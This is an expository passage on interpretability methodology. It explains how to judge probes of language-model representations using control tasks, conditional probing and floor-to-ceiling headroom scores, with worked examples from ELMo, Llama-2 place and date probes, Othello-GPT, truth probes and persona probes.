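On the first layer of ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the small network. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. The vectors were the same throughout, so selectivity depends on the probe as well as the vectors. Dropout, a common regularisation method, did not reliably improve selectivity.

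Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. This table gives the linear probe's results, in percentage points:

| Vectors | Real accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's input vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Part-of-speech probes are less accurate on the second layer than on the first, and barely more accurate than on an untrained network. But probes are also worst at memorising words when trained on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network depend more on word identity, which is often enough to guess the part of speech.

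Comparing a probe with a cosine baseline measures something different from selectivity, because a probe for beaks can be highly selective even if it only detects birds. If the probe and the baseline both score 95%, and the probe scores 50% on random labels, its selectivity is 45 points (95 minus 50) but its gain over cosine similarity is zero. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the vectors genuinely encode the property, which this example contradicts.

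The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A cosine kNN memorises by design and would probably do well on the control task if different uses of a word lie close together. Its selectivity would then be low, but it would still be a useful baseline for the real task.

Other researchers have criticised the control task itself. It gives a word the same tag every time, even a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that prompts the model for the property instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the study, although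 the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe. The vectors contain information about which word they represent, and that information helps with random labels too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors. The message is longer when the probe must memorise many arbitrary cases. Researchers do not need to tune the probe for selectivity first.

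Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct direct answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The probes' AUC exceeded the shuffled control's AUC by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

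A researcher could also apply the second design to beaks by shuffling the labels within each category of animal. Nearly all birds have beaks, so their labels would hardly change, and a probe that only recognised birds would score about as well as before. Unlike ordinary random labels, this control addresses the same problem as a cosine baseline, but only for categories the researcher has identified in advance.

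### Conditional probing

Comparing two separate probes can hide information that only one representation contains. Suppose that 40 of 100 words are always nouns, 40 are always verbs, and the other 20 can be either, like *love*. A baseline B is +1 for words that are always nouns, −1 for words that are always verbs, and 0 for the ambiguous ones. The representation φ(X) is 0 for the first 80 words and +1 or −1 for the ambiguous ones, depending on whether the sentence uses them as nouns or verbs.

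A probe on B gets the 80 fixed words right and half of the other 20 right by chance, for an accuracy of 90%. A probe on φ(X) gets the 20 ambiguous words right and half of the other 80 right by chance, for 60%. The ordinary difference is −30 points, even though φ(X) contains the information about the ambiguous words that B lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the second probe both inputs:

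conditional gain = Perf(\[B; φ(X)\]) − Perf(\[B; 0\])

The brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros only keep the inputs the same length. In the example, a probe that adds the two values gets all 100 words right, so the conditional gain is 10 points. When performance is measured by log loss, the gain estimates a conditional form of usable information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

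Hewitt and colleagues used a model's own input vectors as B and measured what its later layers add. For broad parts of speech in ELMo, the ordinary differences were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage therefore came from losing information that the input vectors already supplied, which supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the input vectors lasted into much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

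The sermon study used the same method, with distance as the baseline. The embeddings could rank the phrases well, but adding them to distance raised mean average precision only from 0.9843 to 0.9845, a gain far smaller than the variation between test folds.

Conditioning on cosine similarity requires more care, because the baseline is computed from the same vector the probe uses. For vectors of length 1, similarity to a centroid is a linear function of the vector, so adding it to a linear probe's input supplies nothing new, and the conditional gain is ideally the same as the ordinary one. The votes of a cosine kNN are not a linear function of the vector, so adding them can help the probe. The conditional gain then measures what the probe contributes beyond the neighbours' votes, even if the probe alone scores lower than the kNN. The researcher must exclude each training item from its own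 neighbours, because otherwise its votes would include its own label, and training would give the votes too much weight.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg defines the floor as the best score that a declared, restricted set of information allows, and the ceiling as the best score that the model's full input allows. A representation that the model computes from its input cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, so no probe can exceed the ceiling. The normalised score is

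U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe matches the floor, and a U of 1 means it recovers all the headroom. U is negative if the probe scores below the floor.

Garg first tested the method in a setting where both reference points could be calculated exactly. Small transformers received the results of several simulated studies and had to estimate the effect that all the studies were measuring. The probe's target was the studies' total precision, which depends partly on how much the true effect varies from study to study. The models had to infer that variation from the reported results. The floor used only the studies' reported error variances.

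When Garg changed the mix of studies, the new data contained less information about the variation, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's R² also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² was not evidence of a worse representation. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading. With only linear decoders, the conditional gain dropped from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom shrank from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share recovered stayed at about 95%.

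Headroom also shrinks when the floor rises. In one set of human cells, the technical quality of the measurements alone predicted a gene-level property with an R² of 0.60. A probe on scGPT, a model of gene activity, scored 0.81 and recovered 57% of the headroom. In another set, where the floor was 0.13, the probe scored 0.57 but recovered a similar share of the headroom, 52%.

### Place names and dates

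Garg also calculated floors for the maps and timelines that Gurnee and Tegmark had decoded from Llama-2. Each floor predicts the coordinates or date from the sequences of two to four characters in the name. These are the R² scores, with a ceiling of 1:

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Llama-2, 7B / 70B | U, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
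| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling accounts for about two thirds of the raw score on world places, but the probes recover most of what remains. Some spelling cues are explicit, as in the input "Iowa's Dallas County". Others probably come from language, because places that share a language often have similar names. The score from spelling alone is even higher than Barenholtz's scores from averaged GloVe vectors, though Garg's decoders included nonlinear ones.

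The 70B model's score of 0.36 on New York lies within the spelling floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, so borough names and street numbers could explain it. This undermines Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that larger models may form maps of individual cities, which they based on the 70B model doing best on New York.

In principle, the letters of a name identify the place as completely as the model's input does. The spelling floor is still lower than the probe's accuracy because a decoder can't learn where most other places are from the training names alone. The headroom above the floor therefore reflects both what Llama-2 learned in its own training and what it computes from the input.

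### The Othello board

In Othello, placing a disc can flip some of the opponent's discs to the other colour. The Othello-GPT researchers trained a transformer on move sequences and decoded the board state from its activations. Garg built three floors, each using more information about the moves than the last, but none computes flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

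The last three columns give U for three probes: a linear probe on black, white or empty (accuracy 0.74), a nonlinear probe on the same labels (0.89), and a linear probe on mine, theirs or empty (0.99).

| Information in the floor | Floor | Black/white, linear | Black/white, nonlinear | Mine/theirs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
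| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

(For mine/theirs, the last floor is 0.81.)

Someone who remembered every disc placed but ignored all the flips would predict disc colours more accurately than the linear black/white probe. A linear probe is almost perfect when the labels are instead relative to the player whose turn it is. If +1 stands for "mine", "black to move" and a black disc, and −1 for their opposites, a disc's colour is the product of the first two values, but a linear probe can only add them. The black/white information is present, as the nonlinear probe's score indicates, but not in a linear form.

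The floor of 0.80 came from a nonlinear decoder, which has an advantage over a linear probe. With linear decoders throughout, the floor is 0.76 and U rises from −0.30 to −0.07 but stays negative. Conditional probing leads to the same conclusion. Adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc lowered linear accuracy by 0.001 for black/white and raised it by 0.18 for mine/theirs.

### Truth and user attributes

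Garg built baselines for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes from the words and character sequences in each statement. Most of these baselines scored near chance, but they reached 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A "larger than" statement is likely to be true when its first number is high, so a probe's high accuracy on these datasets alone is no evidence that the model represents truth.

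Transfer between datasets is much better evidence. After training on the number comparisons, the wording floor scored 0.49 on Spanish translations, while the Llama-2 probes scored 0.97, for a U of 0.94. After training on ordinary and negated statements about cities, the floor scored 0.50 on negated translations, while the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

Transfer can also reverse a cue. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B and 70B probes scored 0.07 and 0.55, so the 13B probe apparently had much the same problem. Garg doesn't calculate U in such cases, because a floor far below chance no longer measures what the wording allows. Dividing by the large apparent headroom would make a poor probe look good.

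The probes for user attributes in role-played conversations fared worst. The accuracies of all four published probes that read an attribute from the model fell within the text floor's 95% interval. A classifier that saw only the user's side of the conversation did as well as one that saw all of it, so the cues came from what the role-played users wrote. The conversations were designed to reveal the attributes, and Garg concludes only that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out a model of the user.

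### Persona scores on the headroom scale

The same formula can put the persona scores of Sun and colleagues on a common scale. In this illustration, the floor is the cosine kNN's score and the ceiling is an AUC of 1, which is attainable from the full input because that input includes the persona prompt.

| Model | Cosine kNN | Linear probe | Raw gap | Share of the remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
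| Llama | 0.771 | 0.972 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Qwen | 0.556 | 0.733 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Mistral | 0.574 | 0.804 | 0.23 | 54% |

For Llama, the calculation is (0.972 − 0.771) / (1 − 0.771) = 0.201 / 0.229 ≈ 0.88. Mistral has the largest raw gap, but Llama's probe comes much closer to perfect separation. Converting the AUCs to signal-to-noise ratios also puts Llama first, with a gap of 1.65, compared with 0.95 for Mistral and 0.68 for Qwen. This conversion assumes Gaussian scores, but a cosine kNN produces many tied scores, which are far from Gaussian.

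These percentages measure how much better the probe does than the cosine kNN, relative to a perfect score. They are not headroom in Garg's sense. Garg's floor is the best score any decoder could get from a restricted input, whereas the cosine kNN uses the same vectors as the probe and restricts only the readout. If Garg's floor were computed from the whole vector, no probe could exceed it. So the 88% does not show that Llama computed anything beyond its input.

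The result also depends on which cosine baseline is used as the floor. If a centroid baseline scored a hypothetical 0.70 for Qwen, the probe would recover 11% of the remaining range instead of 40%.

### Uncertainty

Normalising a score magnifies its errors when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. With a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0.61, raising the probe's score by one point (0.01) raises U by less than 0.03. With a floor of 0.98, it raises U by 0.50. The user-attribute probes had values of U from −0.24 to 0.27 even though each probe scored within 2 points of its floor. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

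A confidence interval should also account for the dependence between items from the same source. Garg therefore resampled whole building complexes for New York, creators for entertainment and games for Othello. For the 7B model on entertainment, uncertainty in the floor alone puts U between 0.71 and 0.78. A full interval would also include uncertainty in the probe's score.

For the personas, the standard deviations across repeated splits were at most 0.006. They measure how much the results depend on which conversations are in the training half, with the same 30 personas every time. To estimate how the gap between the probe and the baseline might differ for other characters, a researcher could calculate it separately for each persona and resample the 30 differences. Using differences also helps because the two methods often do poorly on the same items, so their separate intervals can overlap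 even when one method is reliably better on those items.

### Matched training data

The probe and the baseline need comparable tuning as well as the same training examples. Garg trained the baselines on the original probes' training splits and checked that the text matched the models' input on all 186,669 names and headlines. For each baseline, Garg chose the best of several decoders on separate data and scored it once on the test set. Retraining one of the published New York probes gave an R² of 0.218, compared with the original 0.219, so the two pipelines appear to match.

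A weak baseline or a ceiling that is too low inflates U. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only make a positive U smaller, but the floor may still be too low if a better decoder exists, which would make U too large. Because these two errors work in opposite directions, Garg treats the values for language models as approximate.

The amount of training data can also change the comparison. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, because real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. A centroid can beat a fitted probe when examples are scarce, so reporting both methods at several training sizes would show whether the probe's advantage depends on having many labels.

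### Choosing the baseline in advance

In the Othello table, the same linear probe recovers a third of the headroom over the simplest baseline but scores below the richest one. A researcher could therefore pick a baseline after seeing the results to defend or attack the probe.

Garg recommends stating the restricted information, the full information and the target before seeing any probe scores. If no single baseline is clearly right, the researcher should report a series in which each baseline adds information to the previous one. For cosine similarity, the series could start with the label word, then add positive examples through a centroid, then negative examples through a difference of means. The researcher could report a cosine kNN alongside this series. The researcher should choose k and any cut-offs without using the test set.

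The plan should also include a minimum gain. Sun and colleagues set theirs at 0.05 before the analysis, and Li and Kim based their 5-point minimum on a part of the sentence where no real signal could exist. The second approach has the advantage of measuring how large a meaningless difference can be in the same data. A cosine comparison could do the same by running the probe and the baseline on labels that the vectors cannot encode, such as a coin toss for each item, and recording the difference between the two scores.
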